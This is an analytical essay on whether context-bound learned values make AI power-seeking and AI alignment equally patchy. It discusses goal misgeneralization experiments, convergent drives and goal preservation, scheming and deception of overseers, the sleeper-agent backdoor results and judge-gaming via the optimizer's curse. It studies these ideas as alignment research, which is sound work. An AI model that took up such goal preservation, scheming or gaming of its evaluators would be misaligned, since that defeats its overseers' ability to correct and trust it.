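# The symmetry problem: do context-bound values weaken AI alignment as much as they weaken AI drives?

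## Context-bound values and why the argument cuts both ways

AI alignment is research on making artificial intelligence systems act as their developers intend and avoid serious harm. One of its oldest worries is that a capable system might seek power. Staying switched on, gathering resources and avoiding interference help with nearly any goal, so a system might pursue them whatever its other goals, and come into conflict with people as a result. Some sceptics reply that this argument does not fit the systems that companies actually train. On their view, called the deflationary picture, a trained model has habits and preferences that are each tied to the kind of situation that produced them, and it has no overall goal that stays the same across situations.

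Developers also use training to instill values they want, such as honesty and an unwillingness to help with weapons. If learned values stay tied to familiar situations, these may be absent in unfamiliar ones. Whether the deflationary picture is good news therefore depends on how well good and bad tendencies each carry over from training. It also depends on how much the bad ones would have to carry over to cause a disaster, and how much the good ones must carry over to keep models safe.

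### How training shapes behaviour

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Its developers first train it to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, using an algorithm that repeatedly adjusts the numbers slightly to make the right words more probable. They then fine-tune it by continuing the training on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as the replies of a helpful assistant. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the algorithm makes whatever led to high scores more likely.

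Nobody writes a goal into the model at any stage, as alignment researcher Quintin Pope pointed out on the podcast AXRP in 2023. OpenAI trained GPT-4 to reduce prediction errors, but insofar as GPT-4 has goals, reducing prediction errors is not normally one of them. The training algorithm responds only to situations that come up during training. Situations that differ in kind from the training data are called out of distribution, and a trained behaviour transfers if it still appears in them.

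The best-known demonstration that transfer can go wrong is now dated, and it used a small game-playing network, not a language model. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained the network on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The network received 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else. Its only input was the pixels on the screen. It trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, which differed in layout but always had the coin at the far right, next to a wall.

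The researchers then moved the coin to random places that the character could reach. The agent still dodged the enemies and cleared the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, which means that an agent keeps its skills out of distribution but uses them to pursue something other than the reward it was trained on. To identify what this agent was pursuing, they made the end wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept moving right. The training method also used a critic, a second component that estimates how much reward lies ahead, and the critic tracked the wall instead. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin there made no discernible difference.

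Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour, and more randomness helped further. A DeepMind team repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that scattering coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough to produce an agent that fetched coins anywhere. Success rates in this game can overstate how well an agent has learned to seek the coin, because an agent running right will hit many coins by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline agent that ignored the coin collected it in 55.50%.

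The CoinRun agent's habit of running right transferred very well, through a wall and beyond, so CoinRun is not a case of patchy values. The behaviour the designers intended did not transfer, and a little variety in training was enough to change which of the two the agent learned. The amount of variety needed differs from task to task. When Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the corner of a maze, they had to spread the cheese over quite a large region before the agent stopped relying on location.

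How much of this applies to language models is open to dispute. The philosopher Thorstad (2026) objects in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that many examples of goal misgeneralization depend on very simple systems, and that such errors shrink as systems encounter a broader range of environments. He described one of the game-playing mistakes to the language model GPT-4o, which correctly explained why it would be a mistake. This is some evidence that broad training helps, but recognising a mistake doesn't show that the model would avoid it, and the CoinRun result concerned a system's behaviour.

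### Convergent drives and the fixed goal behind them

Omohundro (2007) made the classic case for worrying about AI and power in *The Basic AI Drives*. He argued that a system with a harmless goal can still be harmful, because sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain drives, meaning tendencies that are present unless designers explicitly counteract them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later argued more generally that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue things that raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. A convergent drive is a tendency to seek such things, such as survival, resources, or keeping one's goals as they are.

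The standard example is a machine that cares only about the number of paperclips in the world. It predicts that there will be fewer paperclips if someone destroys it or changes its goal, so it has a reason to prevent both. The same reasoning applies to a machine that cares only about staples. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known proponent of the view that advanced AI would destroy humanity, has pointed out that a machine that wants both paperclips and staples needs power as much as a machine that wants only one of them.

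Whether the wants persist does make a difference. Suppose an agent values some outcome at 1, and by giving up 0.1 of value now it can get a resource that will later raise the chance of the outcome by 0.3. If the agent will still be pursuing the outcome when it can use the resource, the resource is worth 0.3 and the agent should get it. If there is only a one-in-four chance that it will still be pursuing the outcome, the resource is worth 0.075, less than the agent would give up. Resources and survival are useful later, usually in circumstances unlike the present ones, so they are worth securing in advance only to an agent whose goal will persist.

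Grace (2022) identified the same assumption in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. She argued that the interest in controlling everything follows from utility maximisation, which means always doing whatever scores highest on one consistent measure of outcomes. A system can tend to bring about some result in many circumstances without taking every opportunity to do so. Her example is a machine that runs on a huge number of if-then reflexes and reliably tidies a house, but has no tendency to look for new ways to tidy it or to make itself more consistent. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) similarly objects that convergence scenarios involve a unitary optimiser with one overriding goal, which evolved agents such as humans are not.

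Even if an agent's goal is fixed, the argument is weaker than it looks. Thorstad separates the claim that power would help with many goals from the claim that many agents will pursue it, and both from the much stronger claim that they will pursue it to the point of disempowering humanity. He says that money would serve many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) uses a formal model to conclude that the convergence claim has some truth but may predict little, since we can't always tell which option gives an agent more power without knowing its final goals. He finds that the claim predicts more for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

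Thorstad's bank example is in tension with the deflationary picture, although both are meant to calm the same fear. His scruples protect the bank only if they are active when he has the chance to rob it. He is therefore relying on competing values that hold across situations, while the deflationary sceptic assumes that values are bound to context.

Training can also produce a drive without any planning from a fixed goal, by reinforcing useful behavior directly. In another game that Langosco and colleagues adapted, an agent needed keys to open chests and earned reward only for the chests. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the proportions, it went out of its way to gather all the keys before opening the last chest, though it had no use for half of them. Collecting keys had become a habit in its own right. If training on many kinds of task kept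 rewarding a model for gathering resources or avoiding interruption, the model could develop something like a convergent drive in the same way, without a master goal.

There is a little evidence on whether this happens in language models. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, tested saved copies of one open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, from 16 points in its later training. They gave each copy the same 76 tasks, on themes such as evading shutdown, self-copying and hiding unwanted behaviour, and had another model judge whether the answers showed reasoning of that kind. The rate was 25.0% after fine-tuning on examples. It rose to 46.1% early in reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, then fell to 11.8% in the final release, so reinforcement learning did not simply increase this kind of reasoning.

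The changes were also uneven from task to task. At the peak, such reasoning appeared on 22 tasks where it had been absent after fine-tuning, and it had disappeared from 6 where it had been present. That looks more like a shifting set of separate habits than one drive growing stronger, but a second judge agreed with the first on only 55% of the answers at that point, so much of the change may be noise. The behaviour would count as a drive if it persisted across contexts, but as Alparslan and colleagues note, an answer of this kind does not show that it would.

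### Values as contextual influences

Shard theory, which Pope and the alignment researcher Alex Turner developed in 2022, offers a mechanism for the deflationary picture. It defines a value as a contextual influence on decisions. In their example, a small child drinks some juice and finds it rewarding, and the brain strengthens whatever thoughts and movements led up to the drink. The result is a shard, a learned part of the mind that pushes the child toward juice only when something in the situation activates it, such as the sight of a juice pouch. When several shards are active, they in effect bid against one another to determine the child's plan. No master goal ranks outcomes for all of them.

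Pope adds on AXRP that values shape which plans come to mind, as well as the choice among them. Someone wondering how to get a person's mother out of a burning building thinks of a fire crew. People don't normally think of an explosion that throws her body out of the building, though that would also get her out. A model with human-like habits of thought might likewise never consider most catastrophic plans, at least in settings where those habits are active.

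Shard theory began as an account of people, and its extension to AI relies on the similarity between how people and AI systems learn. Pope and Turner, who developed the theory, have since made different deflationary arguments. Pope and Nora Belrose argue that AI systems have no inner goal to scheme for, while Turner argues that values need not be robust to work.

A version of this picture that circulated on the web forum LessWrong in 2026 uses utility functions. The usual model of a rational agent has a utility function, U(state), that scores every state of the world. In the contextual version, U(state, context), the same state can score high in one context and low in another. The usual model is the special case in which context makes no difference.

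The case for the contextual version rests partly on a counting argument. There are six ways to rank three outcomes, so an agent with a ranking for each of ten contexts could have any of about 60 million combinations. Only six of those use the same ranking throughout, which makes agents with constant preferences a tiny minority of possible agents. This would be decisive if training picked agents at random, but it doesn't. In CoinRun, for example, after the researchers randomised the coin's position in a few levels, the agent learned to fetch the coin, even though countless strange rules also fitted all the training levels. Training favours rules that are easy to learn, and "always prefer the same thing" might be one of them. Defenders of the contextual version reply that pursuing a distant goal requires an accurate model of cause and effect, which is more complicated than reacting suitably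 to each situation as it arises.

Their better argument is that good performance does not show what an agent wants. Suppose the best route through a task runs from A through B and C to D. One agent wants D from the start and plans the route. Another wants B when it is at A, C when it is at B, and D when it is at C. They take identical steps and earn identical rewards, so training does not favor the agent with the constant goal. The two could behave differently only out of distribution.

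The defenders conclude from this that arguments from instrumental convergence no longer apply. An AI trying to take over would push the world further and further from anything in its training, and its goals would probably change before it finished. They do not conclude that AI is safe, since a model might plan to wipe out humanity in one context and drop the plan in another. They also grant that alignment becomes contextual, because what the AI will do depends on the details of its situation.

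"Lapse" is too strong, because a preference can vary with context and still serve a constant goal. Pope describes an experiment in which rats fled from a device that had sprayed very salty water into their mouths. After an injection that mimicked severe salt deprivation, they went straight to it. In the notation above, the value of salt water to the rat changed sign with the context. But one could equally say that the rat had a single aim throughout, a healthy level of salt, and that this aim gave it as much reason to survive as any other would. The convergence argument weakens only where the aims themselves change and do not serve a more lasting aim.

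Even there, an agent might see the change coming. In the earlier calculation, an agent with a one-in-four chance of keeping its goal valued the resource at 0.075, compared with 0.3 if the goal were certain to last. Fixing the goal in place would be worth up to 0.225 to the agent, so instability gives a far-sighted agent a new motive for goal preservation, one of the classic drives. Defenders of the contextual version think an agent is unlikely to fix its goal, because it is hard to constrain behaviour across so many situations and because the agent might regard the way it changes as part of what it is. These reasons may hold for a system that mostly reacts, but they are less convincing for one that makes long plans and knows its own habits.

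### The symmetry argument

The worry about good values can now take the form of an argument:

1. Training works through particular situations, and the values it produces are context-bound: active in some situations and inactive in others.
2. A convergent drive has to show itself across many situations, including ones unlike training.
3. Training is therefore unlikely to produce convergent drives.
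4. Models learn good and bad dispositions in the same way, and so the two transfer equally. *(This is the step that can fail.)*
5. Aligned values, the learned influences that lead a model to act as intended and avoid serious harm, are therefore as patchy as dangerous drives.

The sceptic needs the first three steps. The fourth adds that good and bad dispositions transfer equally, which learning them in the same way does not guarantee. In CoinRun, one algorithm and one reward produced a habit of moving right that transferred and an interest in coins that did not. Langosco and colleagues expect an agent to learn an unintended aim when it is easier to learn than the intended one, for instance because it depends on simpler features or is rewarded more often. None of this concerns whether the aim is good or bad. Good and bad dispositions will transfer differently if they differ in how easy they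 are to learn or in how many situations training covers.

Some of these differences favour safety, because developers deliberately train models to be honest and harmless across a wide variety of conversations, and hardly anyone trains a model to seize power. Others increase the danger. Long tasks of every sort reward persistence and acquiring resources, so models may get broad practice in habits that resemble convergent drives without anybody intending it. A capable model can also work out in a wholly new situation that more money or time would help with its task, and it needs only a temporary goal and general intelligence to do so. To refuse to get the money by fraud, it needs a value that is active at that moment. Language models have plenty of general knowledge, including that fraud is wrong, but that knowledge has to influence the decision.

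Even if drives and values carried over equally well from one context to another, the consequences would differ. Suppose a takeover plan needs a drive to be active in each of 50 situations, and the drive has a 90% chance of being active in each, independently of the others. The plan then has about a 0.5% chance of holding together. If a model's restraint, its tendency to reject a harmful option when one is available, is also 90% reliable, it has the same 0.5% chance of holding across 50 such options. The same inconsistency would therefore almost certainly defeat the plan and almost certainly lead to at least one lapse in restraint. Real situations are not independent, and most lapses would be minor, so a great deal depends on whether a single lapse could do lasting damage.

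Drives and aligned values can each be general or context-bound, which leaves four possibilities.

| Convergent drives | Aligned values | What it would mean for safety |
|---|---|---|
| General | General | Drives and good values meet in every situation, and safety depends on which prevails when they conflict. Tests would be fairly informative, since behaviour in familiar settings would resemble behaviour in new ones. |
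| General | Context-bound | The most dangerous case. The model seeks survival and power everywhere, while its restraint covers only situations that resemble training. Good behaviour in tests would give false comfort. |
| Context-bound | General | The safest case, and the one that optimists need. Power-seeking appears here and there, and restraint is present when it does. |
| Context-bound | Context-bound | The case that the symmetry argument predicts. Long schemes tend to fall apart, but harmful acts can occur in situations that nobody thought to test. The danger depends on how much harm one lapse can do and on how many copies of the model meet the same situation. |

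## Belrose and Pope's case that AIs have no inner goal to scheme for

Optimists need power-seeking to be confined to certain contexts and restraint to apply generally. Belrose and Pope (2024) argue confidently for the first of these in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, an essay on their blog AI Optimists. The essay is about scheming, in which an AI plans to escape and gain power while deceiving people into thinking that it shares their interests. They put the chance that scheming will emerge spontaneously in future AI systems at "perhaps 0.1% or less". Pope confirmed in the comments that he meant any spontaneous scheming, including scheming that doesn't end the world. Neither denies that people could deliberately train an AI to scheme.

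### Counting schemers and counting overfitters

Belrose and Pope argue against the counting argument, which the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith set out in a report on scheming. In training, an AI earns reward over separate stretches of activity called episodes. According to the argument, an AI that cares only about what happens within an episode will score well only if its goal is close to what the reward measures. But an AI that wants something beyond the episode could have almost any goal and still score well, because behaving well during training helps it keep that goal. More goals therefore lead to scheming than to honest good performance, so, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

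Carlsmith prefers a "hazy" version of the counting argument. He argues that there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still earn high reward, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid it.

Belrose and Pope reply with an argument of the same form that leads to a false conclusion. A network overfits when it matches its training examples but fails on new ones. Far more functions overfit than generalise, so by the same reasoning almost every trained network should overfit. Their example is a network that learns to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums. A function assigns one sum to each problem, so there are 19,999 to the power of 100 million possible functions, a number with about 430 million digits.

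The network in their example trained on 992 problems. Ruling out every function that gets any of those wrong shortens the number of possible functions by only 4,267 digits. A function picked at random from the rest would get an unseen sum right about once in 20,000 tries. The share of these functions that would get more than half of the unseen sums right is too small for standard high-precision software to compute, yet networks trained on these problems do learn to add.

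Bad networks are also easy to find. Tom Goldstein and colleagues trained networks to do badly on unseen data. These networks were almost perfect on the training examples but scored below 53% on new ones, where guessing gives 50%. Their settings were close to those of good networks. Ordinary training still reached 98.5% on new examples, so it does not pick at random among the networks that fit the data.

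Both counting arguments rely on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when there is no reason to favour any. But the resulting probabilities depend on how one divides up the possibilities. A LessWrong post, *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026), illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. In it, an equilateral triangle has its corners on a circle, and someone draws a random chord, a straight line between two points on the circle. The probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle depends on how the chord is chosen. Choosing both endpoints at random gives 1/3. Choosing a random point along a radius and drawing the chord through it at right angles to the radius gives 1/2, and choosing the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle gives 1/4.

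### Can better counting save the argument?

In the LessWrong comments on the essay, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger objected that Belrose and Pope should have counted programs, not functions, because many programs compute the same function. A program can be treated as a long string of ones and zeros, with each digit equally likely to be either. If a general rule takes 20 digits to write down, every string that begins with those digits follows the rule, which is about one random string in a million. If memorising the same data takes 40 digits, only about one string in a trillion does that. Programs that follow general rules are therefore much more common than programs that memorise answers, so counting programs correctly predicts that networks generalise.

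Hubinger then counted goals in the same way. With made-up numbers, if the simplest aligned goal takes 15 digits, 10 digits might be enough for "pursue something in the long run", with later digits specifying what to pursue. Any particular long-term goal might take 30 digits in total, more than the aligned goal. But almost any long-term goal will lead to scheming, so the later digits can be anything, and schemers as a group are 2⁵, or 32, times as common as aligned models. The conclusion requires only that specifying some long-term goal or other takes fewer digits than specifying the aligned goal, and Hubinger assumed this for the sake of argument.

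Belrose answered that this is no longer indifference, because it gives exponentially more weight to short programs. She also saw no reason why it should apply to neural networks, since training adjusts the numbers in a network of fixed size rather than searching through programs of different lengths. Hubinger agreed that his model gets a lot about networks wrong, but maintained that counting functions is never sound. He is right that the overfitting parallel refutes only a careless way of counting, but as Belrose says, a better count shows little until someone knows which goals are easy for a network to learn. Hubinger's calculation also assumes that the program has a separate part for its goal, alongside a model of the world and a search procedure, and Belrose and Pope deny that networks will be built like that.

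In a later discussion of the essay, the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes described counting and simplicity as two forms of the same argument. In his example, "The goal is", followed by whatever happens to be in memory, is a shorter specification than "The goal is helpfulness". The argument assumes an AI that can already plan and deceive, so that every goal is compatible with perfect behaviour in training. Byrnes agrees that counting provides negligible evidence of doom if something else rules out that kind of scheming.

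Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued in the same discussion that even if goals are weighted by complexity, or by any reasonable account of what training favours, most of the weight will fall on goals that people don't want. The reviewer he was answering thought this argument also seemed to rule out things that deep learning does well. For instance, developers can train an assistant to follow instructions using English examples, and it will follow them in other languages too. The trained disposition transfers as its developers wanted, though to situations where obeying is still the obvious thing to do.

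In his reply to *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Carlsmith questions whether the failure of one counting argument is much evidence against another. Suppose Bob ate out in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. He seems likely to have eaten Chinese food. Suppose also that Bob played golf last week, although the city has 1,000 cinemas and only 100 golf courses. Counting would have wrongly predicted the cinema, but it is hard to see why that should change anyone's guess about the restaurant. We can learn about scheming from the absence of overfitting only if we know what training selects for and whether schemers have it. They don't obviously lack it, since they perform well on new examples as well as old ones and pursue the same goal in both.

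Belrose and Pope reply that the hazy argument still spreads probability more or less evenly over possible outcomes, and that having more steps between training and goals makes an even spread harder to justify. This is a fair objection to a high probability of scheming, but it doesn't justify a probability as low as 0.1%, because a bad argument for scheming is not evidence against it. Carlsmith also pointed out that Belrose and Pope had left out arguments based on the path training takes. In one, a model first acquires a goal that merely correlates with reward, and later works out that scheming would protect that goal.

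Later writers share the criticism of counting arguments but disagree about how much it weakens them. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares such arguments to the creationist claim that working proteins are too rare to have arisen by chance. In response to *Counting arguments in AI safety*, one commenter argued that among all possible settings of an enormous network, only a tiny fraction of those that produce a superintelligence would produce a friendly one. The post's author replied with another comparison from biology. Hardly any of the DNA sequences that could produce a creature as clever as a mouse produce one with legs, yet evolution readily produces legs. Nobody knows how hard it is to set up a training process that produces "don't kill us" as readily. Unlike Belrose and Pope, the author accepts that counting provides some evidence, but less of it the further the count is from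 how developers train these systems.

### Goals as summaries of behaviour

The second half of Belrose and Pope's essay is closer to the deflationary picture. It responds to a possible defence of the counting argument that they draw from the philosopher Michael Huemer, who would apply the principle of indifference to things that explain but not to the things they explain. If an AI's goal is a real thing inside it that produces its behaviour, one could count goals without counting behaviours, and the parallel with overfitting would be weaker. Belrose and Pope call the view that goals are fundamental in this way "goal realism".

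Carlsmith gives the clearest picture of goal realism, describing an AI with a "goal-achieving engine" and a separate "goal slot". The engine pursues whatever goal is in the slot, much as a satnav plans a route to whatever address the driver enters. Belrose and Pope think that training is unlikely to produce such an AI, because a system that could serve any goal would have to retain a lot of information that is no use for its present tasks and give up shortcuts that work only for those tasks.

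Belrose and Pope favour goal reductionism, the view that talk of goals is just a way of sorting patterns of behaviour. On this view, an AI learns many heuristics that are active in particular contexts, and it may or may not be convenient to sum them up as a goal. They compare the AI to a frog that snaps at flies. Evolution would have rewarded the frog just as well for snapping at small black dots, since the dots around it were usually flies, and they think there is no precise fact about whether the frog is after flies or dots. Evolution only had to produce frogs that behaved suitably in the situations they were likely to meet.

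There are good objections to this. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, noted in the comments that animals turned out very modular even though evolution never trained their parts separately. He thought the criticism of goal realism was probably mostly true of language models and false of people. Carlsmith made a similar point: if he buys a plane ticket because he wants to go to New York and has worked out that the ticket will get him there, a good explanation of his behaviour has to mention that goal. Another commenter remarked that it would hardly matter whether a frog-like AI really wanted flies or black dots if it built a vast structure around the sun to breed flies.

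Belrose and Pope also argue that an explicit goal inside a system need not be what the system as a whole pursues. In a hospital planner, for example, a language model might propose several plans for an operation. A classifier trained on past cases then estimates how likely each plan is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimated risk. The system's explicit objective is to avoid lawsuits, but its behaviour also depends on which plans the language model tends to suggest.

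Belrose and Pope think that increasing the number of plans turns up ones that exploit the classifier's mistakes, such as telling staff to clean the operating room constantly and never operate. They don't think it makes the planner ruthless about avoiding lawsuits. Blackmailing the managers into cancelling all surgery would avoid lawsuits too, but that plan looks nothing like the safe plans in the classifier's training data, so it wouldn't get the best score.

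This is a persuasive account of how a fixed classifier fails under pressure. But a system that predicts the consequences of its actions and keeps learning from the results could adopt a strange plan because it worked. One commenter said that, in the hospital example, model-based planning could produce radical new policies where a filtered language model would break down.

The hospital example is also a problem for optimists. If an explicit objective doesn't make a system avoid lawsuits coherently, then replacing the classifier with one that estimates the patient's chance of recovery won't make the system pursue recovery coherently either. Under enough pressure, the planner might again choose plans that only look like good medicine. And the patient doesn't get the operation even in the original version, where nobody schemes.

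### If "aligned" is only a summary too

The reductionist view applies to the goal of being good as much as to the goal of power. On this view, calling a model honest means that its behaviour fits a certain pattern. Belrose and Pope readily accept this, saying that a system that behaves well is aimed at the right things in every sense that matters in practice. But a summary of past behaviour covers only the situations in which that behaviour occurred, so it isn't enough to predict what the model will do in a new one.

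Belrose and Pope's optimism therefore needs a second claim, that deep learning is "strongly biased toward networks that generalize the way humans want". Otherwise, they say, it wouldn't be economically useful. They also cite work by John Miller and colleagues, who found that performance in training predicts performance on test data very well, even when the test data look fairly different from the training data.

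The evidence for this claim is mostly about skill on ordinary tasks. In the addition example, the new problems are four-digit sums like the old ones. One commenter cited a case in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to multiply small numbers and it did not learn to multiply larger ones. An assistant's economic usefulness is also weak evidence of how it would behave in unusual situations. Customers soon notice if it gives bad answers every day, but they can't see how it would behave given a real chance to seize power. A critic in the comments compared the claim to saying that the laws of ballistics favour hitting the target. Gunners hit targets because they have learned to predict where the shells will land, and their success so far does not prove wrong someone who thinks the next shot will miss.

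Belrose and Pope come close to conceding the point. They write that training data can contain contradictory patterns of goal-directed behaviour, and that it is a major open question which patterns become more or less influential in different out-of-distribution situations. The symmetry argument depends on that question, and an estimate of 0.1% for all future systems seems to assume an answer to it.

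When a critic pressed Belrose and Pope on this, one of them answered that the shift from training to real use is quite mild, since developers periodically train on new data from real use. The reply added that the difference would matter a lot only to someone who already believed that the AI was scheming and would exploit it. The critic's counterexample involved no scheming. A network trained to recognise tanks using daytime photographs with tanks and night-time photographs without them may learn to detect daylight instead. The critic also expected much larger shifts once AI systems run research in data centres and come across opportunities they never had in training.

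Another commenter questioned the comparison with evolution. If evolution's task was to produce creatures that behave suitably in the situations they are likely to meet, it is odd that the birth rate has fallen to 0.78 children per woman in South Korea and 1.0 in China. The reply was that the modern world was not a relevant situation for evolution, and that for AI the relevant period might be the time horizon of its developers. This reply protects the comparison only by excluding the case where circumstances changed most. AI developers, unlike evolution, can look ahead and retrain. Belrose expects future AIs to be much more aligned than humans for roughly this reason, since people will have far more control over AIs than over each other. But developers exercise that control through the situations they think to include in training.

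### Holding both claims together

Someone can consistently believe that an AI's goals are context-bound and that its good behaviour transfers to new situations, because a context-bound goal can still apply in a wide range of contexts. Training can reinforce honesty in millions of conversations on every subject, and the resulting habit might apply widely without any overarching goal behind it. Scheming is harder to learn, because the model has to behave well wherever someone might be watching, recognise the rare occasion when nobody can stop it, and then behave completely differently.

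One reason Belrose and Pope give for doubting that training favours schemers is that neural networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little. A model with this tendency should treat an unfamiliar situation much like the familiar ones it most resembles, so its good behaviour in training would carry over to new situations. A schemer has to change its behaviour sharply in response to a subtle cue, which the same tendency makes harder to learn. This is the best version of the combination because it explains why good behaviour and scheming would transfer differently without assuming that training favours good over bad.

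Some evidence that a network can hold such a sharp switch comes from "sleeper agents", models that Hubinger and his colleagues trained to behave badly when a certain cue appeared. Further safety training removed the deceptive reasoning from small models but not from large ones. When Hubinger cited this work against the optimists' case, a critic replied that the researchers had put the behaviour there on purpose, so the results were weak evidence about whether it would arise naturally. Hubinger conceded that "disprove" had been too strong a word. The results show that large networks can keep a switch of this kind once they have it, but not how often ordinary training would create one.

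The tendency toward gradual change protects good behaviour only where a new situation resembles a familiar one in the features that the network uses. As the tank detector shows, these can differ from the features that people have in mind. The tendency can extend bad habits too. If long tasks have taught a model to get around obstacles, it might also get around obstacles that people put there for a reason. Such a model needn't hide anything, so it would not be a schemer, but it could still be dangerous.

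Belrose and Pope also argued that scheming involves chains of if-then reasoning that would be hard to fit into a network. This argument has dated because, as commenters soon pointed out, systems built on language models can already carry out long chains of reasoning in writing. Belrose and Pope's side replied that each step still only imitates patterns in the training data, so a model will scheme in a given context only if scheming is likely there in the data. That reply is more convincing for models that learn mainly by predicting text than for models trained by reinforcement learning on long tasks, which can earn reward for a strategy that nobody demonstrated. In the discussion of *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, a companion essay by Turner, one participant doubted that such training would lead to doom by default, but granted that training for agency might well produce agency,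 possibly broad in scope.

In a comment on Belrose and Pope's essay, Matthew Barnett agreed with much of it but thought developers might end up rewarding AIs that deceive people over AIs that are honest, because the people and programs that score them make mistakes. This possibility doesn't depend on a goal slot or a counting argument. Belrose answered that she saw no need to address it without a concrete proposal of what it would look like. But goal reductionism should lead us to expect this kind of danger. If behaviour comes first and training shapes it directly, then rewarding deception in enough situations will produce a deceptive model, whether or not it has anything inside it that deserves to be called a goal.

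## Turner's case that values need not be robust to work

Turner asks less of an AI's values than Belrose and Pope, who need good behaviour to carry over almost everywhere. A value is robust if it gives the right verdict in every situation, including ones designed to fool it, and alignment researchers have often assumed that a powerful AI's values must meet this standard. Turner (2022), in *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading*, replies that the standard applies to an AI that tries to get high marks from a judge, but that an AI that simply has the value can manage without it being right in every situation, much as people do.

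### Candy with a rule missing

Turner's main example is a person with a candy shard, much like the small child's juice shard. Turner breaks it down into small rules called subshards, and writes out three of them, with numbers on made-up scales:

1. If candy is in the centre of the person's view, grab it.
2. If hunger is above 50, sugar level is below 6 and the current plan could lead to candy, make getting candy a subgoal.
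3. If someone says "candy" and hunger is above 20, salivate.

A real candy lover would have a few thousand such rules, built up over a lifetime by tens of thousands of rewarding experiences.

Without the third rule, the person no longer salivates at the word "candy" but still grabs candy on sight and plans to get it when hungry, so it would be odd to say that they had stopped valuing it. Turner thinks the same is true of many other changes, such as removing a batch of rules, weakening some of them, or having the third one respond to "sweets" instead.

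Replacing "candy" with "flower" in every rule would matter, because the person would then eat flowers when hungry. So the concept of candy has to survive more or less intact. The value also has to be strong and active in a wide range of situations, and those situations have to come up, since someone who never meets anything that activates the value won't eat much candy. Turner adds that it matters whether the person can reflect on the value.

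Turner concedes part of the symmetry argument by requiring breadth. In a footnote, he quotes Charles Foster, who had discussed the essay with him, warning that an influence trained into an AI in one context won't necessarily be active in another where we want it. Turner also agreed with a commenter that slightly changing the strength of a value could abruptly change which plans the AI prefers. He called this a key source of danger and said he wanted to understand which changes have that effect.

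Candy is an easy example for Turner's case, because someone whose liking for candy is active nine times out of ten still gets about nine tenths of the candy. Turner's other examples, doing well at school and making diamonds, are similar, because missing one chance means losing only that one. Restraint is different, because one missing rule, such as "drop any plan that involves deceiving the people in charge", could cause a disastrous lapse.

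Bad values can also have an effect without being active in every situation. A taste for power could lose several of its rules and still bring an AI a great deal of power over time. In the earlier calculation, the takeover plan failed if the drive lapsed in any of 50 situations, but the plan could still succeed if the drive returned and the AI resumed the work. If Turner is right about candy, sceptics have less reason to be reassured by patchy drives than that calculation suggests.

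A year after the essay, Turner and several colleagues found something like a candy rule in a real network. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), they studied an agent that Langosco's team had trained in mazes with the cheese always near the top right corner. Turner's group tested it in about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and that corner. Guessing that the agent would always reach the cheese was right 71.4% of the time, while a prediction based on three distances in the maze was right 82.4% of the time. The straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict the agent's choice even after accounting for path length, which suggests that seeing cheese nearby activated the agent's pursuit of it.

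Halfway through the network, 11 of 128 grids of numbers tracked the position of the cheese. The researchers could often send the agent to a different part of the maze by raising one number out of 32,768, though they couldn't send it anywhere they liked. A later study of the same network, *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, found grids near the output that in effect meant "go up" or "go right". These grids led the agent to the cheese when it was in its usual region, and often to the top right corner when it wasn't.

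*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* summarises a University of Cape Town master's thesis about an agent that had learned to collect keys in a fixed order to unlock the way to a gem. With the locks gone, the agent could have walked straight to the gem, but it still fetched the blue key first about 93% of the time. This result supports the idea that learned goals depend on context, but such small networks can't test the rest of Turner's argument, which concerns agents that think about their own values.

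### Working hard, or getting marked for it

Turner contrasts the candy lover with an agent that searches for whatever plan a judge will rate highest. In his illustration, a mother wants her badly behaved son to take school seriously. She could make him care about working hard and behaving well, or make him care extremely strongly about doing things she would rate as working hard and behaving well.

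At first it makes no difference which she chooses. But a boy who cares about her ratings will start to notice her weaknesses. She has a crush on the gym teacher and rates plans a little higher if they involve being near him, so the boy spends more time at the gym and less on his work. If he becomes vastly more intelligent, he may find that drawing strange scribbles on a blackboard with his head tilted at 63 degrees would get a rating of 10 million from his mental model of her. A good plan normally gets 8 or 9. A boy who cares about work has no reason to draw the scribbles, because he can see that drawing them isn't work.

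The underlying problem is the optimizer's curse, which means that the option that looks best is likely to be one the judge has overrated. Suppose a set of plans are all equally good, and the judge's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one mark. On average, the top-rated plan out of 10 is overrated by about 1.5 marks, the top out of 1,000 by 3.2, and the top out of a million by 4.9. Real judges can do much worse, as the classifier in the hospital example did when it favoured never operating.

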